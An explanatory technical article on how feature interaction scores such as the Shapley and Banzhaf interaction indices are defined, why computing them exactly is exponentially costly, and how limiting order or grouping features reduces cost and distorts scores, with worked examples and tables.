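# The computational cost of feature interaction explanations, and the methods that reduce it

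## What is an interaction score, and what has to be computed to get one?

An interaction explanation of a single prediction by a machine learning model gives each group of input features a score, which measures what the features contribute together beyond what they contribute separately. Feature attribution, which is more common, scores each feature individually. The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the proceeds.

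Scores for single features can hide effects that occur only when features are combined. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) points out that in genomics and language, a feature often means little on its own. Scores for groups of features capture these effects, but the usual exact scores depend on the model's output for every subset of the features. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into estimating the scores from far fewer outputs.

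### Masking and the value function

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as a running example for a sentiment classifier. With words as features, the sentence has n = 6. "Never" and "fails" are both negative words, but together they express praise. Methods that score one word at a time miss this and give each of the two words a positive score, which could wrongly suggest that "fails" is positive on its own.

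To find out what a word contributes, we can mask it, which means replacing it with a neutral placeholder, and run the model again. Masking the third word of the review changes the input to "Her acting ___ fails to impress", and the model's score goes from positive to negative. The set of all n features is N, and the set of features left visible is a coalition, written T. The value function v assigns each coalition a number v(T), which is the model's output when only the features in T are visible. So v(N) is the output for the whole sentence, and v(∅) is the output when every word is masked. In the review example, the output is the logit of the positive class, the raw score that the model computes before turning it into a probability.

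Everything that follows uses only v, so the same methods work on very different models. For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues use a measure of how likely the model is to produce its original answer when part of the input is hidden. For a photograph, they divide the image into a 6 by 8 grid and blur the hidden cells. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats attention heads, which are components inside a language model, as the features, and v(T) is the model's accuracy on a set of history questions with the heads outside T switched off. It also treats training images as features, in which case computing a single value v(T) requires training a new model on the images in T.

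An evaluation, meaning one computation of v(T), can therefore require anything from a quick run of a small classifier to a full training run. Evaluations usually take up most of the computation, so Kolpaczki and colleagues measure how much computation a method needs by its budget B, the number of evaluations it may make.

The choice of placeholder also matters. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) mentions a zero vector, a word outside the model's vocabulary, and the feature's average over the training data. One can also retrain the model without the feature. Each option gives a different v and therefore different scores. An estimator cannot correct for a poor choice because it uses only the v it is given.

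### The discrete derivative

The effect of adding feature i to a coalition T is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). For two features i and j, neither of them in T, the natural step is to add both and then subtract the two separate effects. What remains is

Δ_{i,j} v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is the discrete derivative for a pair, and it takes four evaluations. Let i be "never", j be "fails" and T the other four words. The first term is the score of the full sentence, which is high. The term without "never" is low, as Kang and colleagues found. The term without "fails" is probably low too, because "never" is then the only negative word left. The term without either word is probably high, because "Her acting ___ ___ to impress" contains nothing negative. Adding the two high terms and subtracting the two low ones gives a clearly positive derivative. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect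 any sound sentiment model to show an interaction between a negation and the word it modifies, and they write that a network with no detectable interaction there needs fixing.

The derivative is zero when adding i has the same effect whether or not j is present. It is positive when the presence of one feature raises the effect of the other, and negative when it lowers that effect, which happens when two features carry much the same information. Butler and colleagues find such redundancy among near-identical training images.

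For a larger group one repeats the operation. The derivative for a triple is the pair's derivative with the third feature present, minus the pair's derivative with it absent. Written out for any group S and any coalition T that contains none of S, the result is

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L),

where |S| is the number of features in S. The sum has 2^|S| terms, so a pair needs four evaluations, a triple eight, and so on.

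A small game with four features makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let v(T) be the sum of these amounts:

- 1 if feature 1 is in T;
- 4 if features 2 and 3 are both in T;
- 2 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all in T.

Feature 4 has no effect. The derivative for {2,3} is v({2,3}) − v({2}) − v({3}) + v(∅) = 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 when all other features are masked, and 7 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6 when feature 1 is present. Features 2 and 3 interact more strongly when feature 1 is present, so no single coalition gives *the* interaction between them.

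### From derivatives to an index

An interaction index settles the matter by averaging. A cardinal interaction index has the form

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} w(|T|) · Δ_S v(T),

where the weight w depends only on the sizes of T and S. The class is broad. As Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, recount, Grabisch and Roubens proved that it contains every index that satisfies three conditions: the index is linear in v, it treats interchangeable features alike, and it gives zero to any group with a feature that never changes v.

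Two members of the class have simple weights, which *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents side by side. In these weights, C(m,t) is the number of ways to choose t items from m.

- Shapley interaction index: w = 1 / ((n − |S| + 1) · C(n − |S|, |T|))
- Banzhaf interaction index: w = 1 / 2^(n − |S|)

The Banzhaf index weights all coalitions of features outside S equally. The Shapley index gives each coalition size the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. There are few very small or very large coalitions, so each one gets more weight than a mid-sized one. When S is a single feature, the two indices reduce to the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value, respectively.

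In the example, the pair {2,3} has four coalitions outside it: ∅, {1}, {4} and {1,4}. The derivatives are 4, 6, 4 and 6. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley interaction is 4/3 + 1 + 2/3 + 2 = 5. The Banzhaf interaction is the plain average, which is also 5. (The two agree here because only one other feature affects the pair. For single features they differ.)

An exact score for even one pair requires the model's output on all 2^n coalitions, which means 16 outputs in the four-feature game and 64 for the review sentence. Any coalition U splits in exactly one way into a part inside S and a part outside S, so each coalition appears exactly once when we write out all the derivatives in I(S), and neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf weight is ever zero. Every group's score uses these same outputs, so once we have the complete table of v, we can compute the score of every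 other group without running the model again.

The Shapley-Taylor and faithful Shapley indices are designed to satisfy a property called efficiency, which the Shapley interaction index does not satisfy. Efficiency requires the scores of all groups of up to k features to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where k is the maximum order, the size of the largest group that receives a score. In the example, v(N) − v(∅) is 7, but the Shapley interaction scores of the single features and pairs add up to 14.

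The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues scores a group smaller than k by its derivative at the empty coalition, where all other features are masked. The score of a group of exactly k features is a weighted average of its derivatives over all coalitions, so it also includes the effects of larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead defines the faithful Shapley index by a fitting problem. The index is the set of scores that minimizes the weighted squared error between v at each coalition and the sum of the scores of all groups inside that coalition, with an exact match required at the empty and full coalitions.

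The choice among the four indices affects which estimators apply. Fumagalli and colleagues report that, before *SHAP-IQ*, researchers estimated Shapley and Shapley-Taylor interactions by sampling random orderings of the features, and faithful Shapley interactions by regression. They also note that no simple formula in terms of discrete derivatives was known for the lower-order faithful Shapley scores.

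### Möbius coefficients

The four-feature game came as a sum of terms of the form "add this amount if all these features are present". Any value function has such a description, and only one. The amount that belongs to the group S is its Möbius coefficient,

a(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

and v(T) is the sum of a(R) over all groups R contained in T. Comparing this with the general derivative shows that a(S) is Δ_S v(∅), the derivative at the empty coalition. The game has three non-zero Möbius coefficients, a({1}) = 1, a({2,3}) = 4 and a({1,2,3}) = 2. The other 13 are zero.

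Once the Möbius coefficients are known, the indices can be computed with short sums. An AND term equals 1 when all the features in a set R are present and 0 otherwise. Its derivative for a group S at a coalition T is 1 if S lies inside R and T contains the rest of R, and 0 otherwise. When S lies inside R, the index of the AND term is therefore the total weight of the coalitions that contain the other |R| − |S| features of R.

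Under the Banzhaf weights, T is a random coalition that includes each feature outside S independently with probability 1/2. T therefore contains every feature of R outside S with probability 1/2^(|R|−|S|).

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a random procedure equivalent to using the Shapley weights. They merge S into one player, shuffle it with the remaining features, and let T be the set of features that come before it. T contains the rest of R when the merged player comes after the other |R| − |S| features in R. Each of these |R| − |S| + 1 items is equally likely to come last, so the probability is 1/(|R| − |S| + 1).

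Since v is a sum of AND terms and both indices are linear, it follows that

Shapley interaction: I(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

Banzhaf interaction: I(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T) / 2^(|T|−|S|)

The Shapley interaction of {2,3} is then 4 + 2/2 = 5, as before. For {1,2} it is 0 + 2/2 = 1. The game has no separate term for features 1 and 2, so their whole score is a share of the term for {1,2,3}. The Shapley values are computed the same way. Feature 1 gets 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, features 2 and 3 get 4/2 + 2/3 = 8/3 each, and feature 4 gets 0. These values add up to 7.

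The Möbius coefficient of a small group S takes few evaluations because it needs only the coalitions inside S. For example, a({2,3}) takes four evaluations whatever the value of n. The heavy computation comes from the sum over T ⊇ S, which includes every larger group that contains S, up to N itself.

### Fourier coefficients

The same function can also be a sum of parities. The parity of a group S equals +1 when an even number of its features are in T and −1 when the number is odd, which is (−1)^|S∩T| in symbols. With the normalisation that Butler and colleagues use,

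F(S) = (1/2^n) · Σ_{T ⊆ N} (−1)^|S∩T| · v(T)

v(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ N} (−1)^|S∩T| · F(S).

F(S), the Fourier coefficient of S, is the average of v over all coalitions, taken with alternating signs. F(∅) is the mean of v, which is 7/4 here.

The Banzhaf interaction index is a rescaled Fourier coefficient. To see this, put the formula for the derivative into the Banzhaf average:

I(S) = (1/2^(n−|S|)) · Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L).

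Now write U for T ∪ L. Each coalition U arises exactly once, with L = U ∩ S, so the double sum becomes a single sum over all U ⊆ N. The sign becomes (−1)^|S| · (−1)^|U∩S|, and the factor 1/2^(n−|S|) equals 2^|S| / 2^n. Hence

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · (1/2^n) · Σ_{U ⊆ N} (−1)^|S∩U| · v(U) = (−2)^|S| · F(S).

Kang and colleagues derive the same result from the Möbius coefficients. A circulating version of the conversion table in *ProxySPEX* gives the Banzhaf interaction of a group T as −2F(T), which is right only for single features. For {2,3}, where F = 5/4, it would give −5/2, but the correct value is 4 · 5/4 = 5. When comparing papers, it also matters whether a coalition is the set of masked features or the set of unmasked ones. If it is the set of masked features, F(S) changes sign for every group S of odd size, and the formula becomes 2^|S| · F(S).

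The other indices need more than one Fourier coefficient each. Kang and colleagues derive the conversions, among them

a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

Shapley interaction: I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1),

where the second sum runs only over those T ⊇ S whose size differs from |S| by an even number. For feature 1 this gives −2 · (−3/4 − 1/12) = 5/3, the Shapley value found above.

The table lists all the quantities for the four-feature game, with maximum order k = 2 for the Shapley-Taylor and faithful Shapley indices. Any group that contains feature 4 has a zero in every column.

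| Group | Möbius | Fourier | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faithful Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 7/4 | – | – | – | – |
| {1} | 1 | −3/4 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| {2} | 0 | −5/4 | 8/3 | 5/2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| {3} | 0 | −5/4 | 8/3 | 5/2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 5/4 | 5 | 5 | 14/3 | 5 |
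| {1,2,3} | 2 | −1/4 | 2 | 2 | – | – |

The game has three non-zero Möbius coefficients and eight non-zero Fourier coefficients. An AND of r features expands into parities over all 2^r subsets of those features, so the term for {1,2,3} alone produces all eight Fourier coefficients, and the two smaller terms only change their sizes. Likewise, a single parity of r features expands into 2^r AND terms. A model's value function can therefore have few non-zero coefficients in one basis and many in the other, which matters for any method that saves evaluations by looking only for the few large coefficients.

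## Why does exact computation become infeasible?

Without prior knowledge of a model, any of its coefficients could be nonzero, so an exact calculation requires all 2^n evaluations. It must also compute and store a score for each of the C(n,k) groups of k features, and each discrete derivative is a sum of 2^k terms.

| n | Coalitions (2^n) | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
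| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 × 10^301 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 8.25 × 10^12 |

At high orders, the number of scores is a barrier even if evaluations take no time. At 8 bytes each, the scores for all pairs among 1,000 features fit in 4 megabytes, while the scores for all groups of five would take 66 terabytes. Scoring only pairs removes that barrier but still requires all 2^n evaluations.

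The 2^k terms in the derivative for a group of k features add the least computation, since even a group of five has only 32. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows how to avoid them by replacing the model with a surrogate that is linear in each input separately. The surrogate's output with feature i on, minus its output with feature i off, equals its output when the input at i is the difference between the on and off values. Making this substitution for all k features gives the whole derivative in one evaluation.

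### What one evaluation costs

For a language model, an evaluation takes at least one forward pass, or one run of the network on the masked text. For tabular data it often takes many runs, because researchers commonly fill a masked column with values from a set of background rows, rather than one fixed value, and average the outputs. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses 100 background rows, and at that rate a full table of v for 20 features takes about 105 million predictions. As Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, the average is also only an estimate of v(T), so even a complete table can contain noise. In data valuation, where the features are training examples, each evaluation is a training run.

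The next table converts these evaluation counts into running times, assuming that evaluations run one after another. The times per evaluation are also assumed, and are meant to represent a small tabular model, a language model and a short training run.

| n | 1 millisecond each | 100 milliseconds each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 1.7 minutes | 7 days |
| 20 | 17 minutes | 29 hours | 20 years |
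| 25 | 9 hours | 39 days | 640 years |
| 30 | 12 days | 3.4 years | 20,000 years |
| 100 | 4 × 10^19 years | 4 × 10^21 years | 2 × 10^25 years |

Running a thousand machines in parallel makes room for only about ten more features, because each feature doubles the number of coalitions and 2^10 is 1,024. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) rules out exact enumeration for language models for this reason. Exact enumeration is also infeasible for models that match images with captions. Thies and colleagues explain one such model, CLIP, on inputs with about 60 to 72 features, and each evaluation runs both an image encoder and a text encoder. Their largest budget is 100,000 evaluations, which covers roughly one in ten trillion coalitions when there are 60 features.

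### From the full table to the scores

Once all 2^n coalition values are available, computing every Möbius coefficient from its definition requires summing 3^n terms in total, about 3.5 billion for 20 features. The fast Möbius transform computes the same coefficients with n · 2^(n−1) subtractions, about 10.5 million. For each feature i in turn, it updates the entry for every coalition that contains i by subtracting the current entry for the same coalition without i.

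Here is the transform on the game from the previous section, leaving out feature 4, which has no effect.

| Coalition | v | After feature 1 | After feature 2 | After feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

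The last column holds the Möbius coefficients. Computing Banzhaf interactions from them takes n more passes in the other direction, one per feature. The pass for feature i adds half the entry of each coalition containing i to the entry of the same coalition without i. The entry for {2,3} becomes 4 + 2/2 = 5, which is the correct value. Shapley interactions use the weight 1/(m+1), which is the average of p^m over all p between 0 and 1. They can therefore be computed by running the same passes with p in place of one half and averaging the results over p. The results are polynomials in p, so about n/2 well-chosen values of p are enough to compute the average exactly.

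The faithful Shapley index looks harder because its definition is a fitting problem over all coalitions. Tsai and colleagues found a formula for it in terms of Möbius coefficients, which Kim and Lee use as their starting point. For maximum order k,

I(S) = a(S) + c(S) · Σ_{T ⊃ S, |T| > k} [C(|T|−1, k) / C(|T|+k−1, k+|S|)] · a(T),

where c(S) = (−1)^(k−|S|) · C(k,|S|) · |S| / (k+|S|). In the example with k = 2, the only group larger than k with a non-zero coefficient is {1,2,3}. The score of {2} is then 0 − (2/3) · (1/4) · 2 = −1/3.

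The weights in this formula depend only on the sizes of S and T, so an algorithm that goes through the features one by one only has to track how many so far are in S and how many are in T. Kim and Lee write the whole map from v to the scores as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays, one per feature, that pass these counts along. The running time is O(k² n³ · 2^n) and the peak memory is O(kn · 2^n).

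With k = 3 and 14 features, TT-FSI took 25 milliseconds, and the exact mode of shapiq, an open-source library for interaction scores, took 2 seconds. At 16 features, shapiq ran out of memory. At 20 features, TT-FSI needed about 8 seconds and 1.9 gigabytes of memory.

Part of this advantage comes from a weakness in the version of shapiq that Kim and Lee tested, which stores its weights as a full 2^n by 2^n matrix although only the diagonal is non-zero. For 16 features, that matrix alone takes 34 gigabytes. An appendix to *TT-FSI* compares the method more fairly with an ordinary program that uses fast subset transforms. On a normal processor, this program took 38 milliseconds for 16 features, and TT-FSI took 156. On a graphics processor in single precision, TT-FSI was faster, taking 41 milliseconds for 20 features against 158. For someone without a graphics processor, the simpler transform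 seems the better choice.

Kim and Lee also report that sampling methods with a budget of 10,000 evaluations were slower and less accurate than TT-FSI. The speed comparison is plausible for small n and models that are fast to evaluate, but the accuracy figures are doubtful. With ten features, the budget is large enough to cover all 1,024 coalitions, yet two different estimators show the same error of 0.39 at k = 4. This looks more like a mismatch between the quantities compared than sampling error.

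None of these algorithms reduces the number of evaluations. For the small models in *TT-FSI*, filling the table for 20 features took about 2.5 seconds, less time than computing the scores. With a language model at the assumed 100 milliseconds per evaluation, filling the table would take 29 hours, and computing the scores would add only a few seconds.

### Why exact benchmarks stop at about 25 features

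Kim and Lee put the limit of their method at about 25 features. By their memory bound, memory use would grow from 1.9 gigabytes at 20 features to about 75 gigabytes at 25. Thies and colleagues also enumerate all coalitions in their benchmark only when there are at most 25 features. They usually explain 30 inputs per dataset, which would take about a billion evaluations at 25 features.

When n is too large for enumeration, researchers measuring approximation error need another source of exact scores. For tabular data, they explain tree models, whose structure allows exact scores to be computed without enumeration. For graph neural networks, they use another specialised exact algorithm. They also build synthetic games from randomly chosen Möbius coefficients, so the exact scores are known in advance. No exact scores are available for CLIP, so they measure how well an explanation predicts the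 model's behaviour when parts of the input are hidden. Published error figures for large n therefore come mostly from models whose structure makes exact computation feasible, and they may not carry over to other models.

### A value function with one hidden coalition

For one common kind of guarantee, a simple example shows that no algorithm can get the scores without looking at every coalition. Let v(T) be 0 for every coalition, except possibly for one unknown coalition H, where it is 1. The features in H have positive Shapley values if H exists, but otherwise all Shapley values are 0.

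Suppose a method guarantees that each estimate is within a fixed factor C of the true value. It must return exactly 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it has to determine whether H exists. Musco and Witter conclude that this takes about 2^n evaluations when the method can only query v. Randomized methods have the same problem. If H is equally likely to be any coalition, 10,000 evaluations of a game with 20 features find it about 1% of the time.

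Knowing how v works internally does not help in general either. If v is a logical circuit, deciding whether any coalition gives a non-zero output is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

Musco and Witter make the argument for single features, but it extends to interactions. The derivative Δ_S v(T) is non-zero only when T contains exactly the features of H that are outside S. The Shapley and Banzhaf weights are never zero, so if H exists, every group S has a non-zero score.

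These scores are tiny, however. With 20 features, the Banzhaf interaction of any pair is plus or minus 1/2^18, or about 0.000004. An estimate of 0 violates the multiplicative error guarantee, but its error of about four millionths is negligible for most practical purposes.

Musco and Witter therefore aim for a different guarantee for Shapley values, which are the solution of a regression problem. Their method finds estimates that fit almost as well as the true solution, using a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than n. How close the estimates are to the Shapley values themselves depends on γ, the squared misfit of the best additive approximation to v divided by the squared size of that approximation. In the hidden-coalition game, γ equals C(n,|H|) − 1, which is 184,755 when H contains 10 of 20 features, and the guarantee is almost uninformative. On four real datasets with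 4 to 12 features, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40. Four datasets with so few features are limited evidence, but they suggest that ordinary models are far from the worst case.

### Hardness by model and data distribution

A second group of results concerns algorithms that can read the model's full description. Most of them show that a problem is NP-hard or #P-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make it possible to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time, including deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

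The value function in these results averages the model f over the masked features in one of two ways. The conditional version draws the masked features from their distribution given the visible ones, while the interventional version draws them independently of the visible ones. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for independent features, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, and vice versa, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows because the Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the expected output, so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the expected output.

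In the other direction, Shapley values can be computed from expected outputs by interpolation. Each feature keeps its value from the explained input with probability z/(1+z), for some number z, and is otherwise drawn from its usual distribution. The expected output under this mixture, multiplied by (1+z)^n, equals Σ_t z^t · V_t, where V_t is the sum of v(T) over all coalitions of size t. Computing the expected output for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations that can be solved for every V_t. Because Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, doing this once with feature i fixed at its value and once with it masked gives the feature's Shapley value.

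Whether Shapley values are easy to compute thus depends on whether averages of the model's output are easy to compute. The average output of a linear regression is its output at the average input, and averages over a decision tree are also easy to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the problem is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations. The logistic regression result applies to the predicted probability. The model's logit is linear, so Shapley values for the logit are easy to compute.

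Dependence between features makes exact computation harder. The conditional version is NP-hard even for a trivial classifier under a naive Bayes distribution, one of the simplest distributions with dependent features. It is #P-hard when the distribution is given by the rows of a dataset.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to interventional values and to hidden Markov models, a family of distributions for sequences that includes independent features and datasets as special cases. The table gives the paper's summary for the Shapley values of a single prediction.

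| Model | Value function | Independent features | Rows of a dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, tree ensemble for regression | Interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear regression, decision tree, tree ensemble for regression | Conditional | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Tree ensemble for classification | Either | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

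A regression ensemble sums the outputs of its trees, so its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. A classification ensemble converts the total into a class label, which breaks this additivity. Marzouk and colleagues also prove hardness for several kinds of neural network, even in the simplest setting, where a fixed reference value replaces each masked feature.

Approximating Shapley values can be hard too. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) study formulas that are an OR of several ANDs. A well-known fast randomised algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of such a formula to within any chosen relative error, but they prove that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for Shapley values. Under the same assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide which of two features has the smaller Shapley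 value, even for formulas without negations.

### What carries over to interactions

The results by model class so far concern single features. For interactions, *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) gives the main result. It assumes independent features and considers indices whose weights depend only on coalition size, such as the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. These indices can be computed in polynomial time exactly when expected outputs can. Interaction scores are therefore tractable for decision trees but not, in general, for logistic regression.

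The hardness part of this result relies on the fact that an interaction index scores single features too, so an algorithm for the whole index would also solve the single-feature problem. It does not separately show that the score of a pair is hard to compute.

The Banzhaf index also takes fewer expected outputs to compute than the Shapley value. It averages over random coalitions in which each outside feature is present half the time, and this average is itself an expected output under another distribution with independent features. Barceló and colleagues show that a single-feature Banzhaf value is the difference between two expected outputs, and that the value for a group of fixed size takes a fixed number of them. A pair takes four, one for each term of the derivative. By comparison, a single-feature Shapley value takes 2n by the interpolation method.

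### What the hardness results leave open

The hardness results apply to the worst cases in a class, and to computing exact answers, correct rankings or estimates with a bounded relative error. A bounded absolute error is much easier to achieve. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives a simple example for the Banzhaf index. The interaction of i and j equals the Banzhaf value of the two features merged into one player, minus the value of j in the game without i, minus the value of i in the game without j. Each of these three values is an average over random coalitions, so it can be estimated by sampling. If the outputs of v lie in a fixed range, the number of samples needed to estimate one score within a given absolute error does not depend on n.

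Interaction scores can be estimated by sampling because they are averages over coalitions. Some other explanations have to be found by search, such as the smallest set of features that fixes a classifier's output with a given probability. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of that set to within a reasonable factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

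Structure in v can also remove the need for exponentially many evaluations. Suppose a model has 100 features, and the Möbius coefficient of every group larger than a pair is zero. The model then has at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 non-zero coefficients. Each group's coefficient depends only on the values of v for coalitions inside that group, so evaluating v on the 5,051 coalitions of at most two features determines every score exactly.

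## What is saved, and what is lost, by limiting the order or grouping features?

The 100-feature model above needs only 5,051 evaluations because it has no interactions larger than pairs. Researchers usually limit the order of an explanation without knowing whether this is true of their model, and report only single features and pairs. For a 600-word document with words as features, the explanation then lists 600 words and 179,700 pairs instead of 2^600 groups.

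Limiting the order shortens the list of scores, but computing them exactly generally takes just as many evaluations, because a pair's score still depends on every coalition. Only the Shapley-Taylor scores below the top order need fewer evaluations.

Evaluating only coalitions of at most two features gives the Möbius coefficients of single features and pairs, but these can mispredict the output for the full input. In the four-feature game, they are 1 for {1} and 4 for {2,3}, which predicts an output of 5 when the true output is 7. The error is the sum of the coefficients of all larger groups, and a 600-word document could have a great many of those. The model would also be running on texts with at most two visible words, which look nothing like the document.

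### Where the larger effects go

When a model has interactions larger than the order limit, their effects still enter the reported scores, and each index distributes them differently. An example is a single AND term that adds 1 when five particular features are all present, with the order limited to k = 2.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/5 | 1/4 | 3.5 |
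| Banzhaf interaction | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1.56 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Faithful Shapley | −1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

When a term has more features than the top order k, the Shapley interaction index averages it into every smaller group of those features and counts it several times. The Shapley-Taylor index instead assigns the whole term to groups of size k. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove this by adding the features in a random order. The term's full weight goes to whichever k of its features come last, and each set of k is equally likely to come last, so a term with r features gives each of its size-k subsets a share of 1/C(r,k).

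In the four-feature game, the term for {1,2,3} has weight 2 and contains three pairs, so each pair receives 2/3. The pair {2,3} also has its own weight of 4, for a total of 4 + 2/3. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} get 2/3 each, feature 1 gets 1, and these values add up to 7.

The faithful Shapley index fits the five-feature term by least squares, which gives each individual feature a score of −1/5, although no feature ever lowers the output. These negative scores offset the scores of the pairs. When four of the five features are present, the true value is 0, while the faithful scores add up to 0.4 and the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 0.6. The faithful scores are therefore closer to the true value here, but a reader who takes an individual feature's score as its own effect will get the sign wrong.

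Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the choice of index changes the sign of the interaction. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and friction between each pair present reduces the total by p, so v(T) = |T| − p · C(|T|,2) when at least two people are present and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.1, the derivative for a pair is negative in every coalition except the empty one, where adding the pair makes the task possible. The faithful score for a pair is −0.091, the Shapley interaction is 0, and the Shapley-Taylor score is +0.1. The empty coalition gets 18% of the weight in the Shapley-Taylor index, compared with 10% in the Shapley interaction index and under 5% in the faithful index. At 18%, its positive derivative outweighs the negative derivatives in all the other coalitions.

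If a model has no interactions above order k, the Shapley-Taylor and faithful scores both equal the Möbius coefficients. Raising k is therefore a useful check for distortion. In the four-feature game, {1,2} has a faithful score of 1 at k = 2 and 0 at k = 3, because its whole score at k = 2 was a share of the triple's interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe choosing k as a trade-off between this kind of distortion and the length of the explanation.

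### Merging features into groups

Grouping reduces the number of evaluations. If we divide the n features into m groups and always keep or mask a group as a whole, there are 2^m coalitions instead of 2^n. The scores are exact for the new game, in which the players are groups, but its interactions differ from those between the original features. The Möbius coefficient of a set of groups is the sum of the original coefficients of every feature set that includes at least one feature from each of those groups and none from any other group.

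Let u(A) be the output when the groups in A are visible and all others are masked. It equals the sum of a(R) over every set of features R that lies within those groups. Each R touches one particular collection of groups, and R lies within the groups in A exactly when A includes that whole collection. We can therefore sort the terms of the sum by the groups they touch:

u(A) = Σ_{C ⊆ A} b(C), where b(C) = Σ a(R) over all R that lie within the groups in C and touch each of them.

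A value function has only one Möbius expansion, so b(C) must be the Möbius coefficient of C in the merged game.

Merging features 2 and 3 of the four-feature game into one group, written [23], turns their interaction into a single-feature effect. The group's coefficient is a({2}) + a({3}) + a({2,3}) = 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. The three-way interaction among features 1, 2 and 3 becomes a pairwise interaction between feature 1 and [23], with coefficient a({1,2}) + a({1,3}) + a({1,2,3}) = 2.

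The merge also changes the scores of features outside the group. Feature 1's Shapley value rises from 5/3 to 1 + 2/2 = 2. The group's value is 4 + 2/2 = 5, while its two members had 8/3 each, or 16/3 in total. With the Banzhaf index, the score of two merged features is the sum of their separate scores, which is 5/2 + 5/2 = 5 here. Tsai and colleagues call this property generalized 2-efficiency. It covers merging only two features at a time. If an AND of three features has weight 1, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, for a sum of 3/4, but merging all three at once gives a value of 1.

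Suppose the 600-word document has 40 sentences of 15 words each. Grouping the words by sentence reduces the number of pairs from 179,700 to 780. Of the original pairs, 4,200 lie inside a sentence and are merged into single-sentence effects. The other 175,500 are spread over the 780 sentence pairs, 225 to each. A sentence pair's coefficient also includes the coefficient of every larger set that combines words from the two sentences, so it is a sum of about a billion word-level coefficients.

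When words are grouped into sentences, some of their interactions may cancel. If word 1 interacts with word 2 at +3 and with word 3 at −3, and words 2 and 3 are both in another sentence, the merged interaction is 0. More sampling at the sentence level can't recover the two original interactions.

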